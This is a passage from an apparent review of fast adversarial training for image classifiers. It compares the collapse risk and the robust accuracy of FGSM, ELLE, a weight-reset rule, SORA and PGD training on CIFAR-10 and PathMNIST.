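The table understates the risk of collapse because Pan and Yao keep the network from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy under PGD. Plain FGSM can therefore score 37.3% even though training with it typically collapses. The spread between runs still shows some of the risk. Random starts had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, and ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

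In Pan's later work, training resets the network to its averaged weights when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. After about 63 minutes of training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost equal to that of PGD training with weight averaging. Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.9% accuracy.

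The benchmark covers only three datasets, all of everyday photographs, and methods that do well there can fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 1.0% after training with random starts, 1.9% with N-FGSM and 35.5% with SORA. ELLE beat SORA by five points on the same data with a different architecture. But PGD training reached 40.8% with two steps and 50.7% with ten, so on these images one extra gradient step helped more than SORA's adjustments to a single step.
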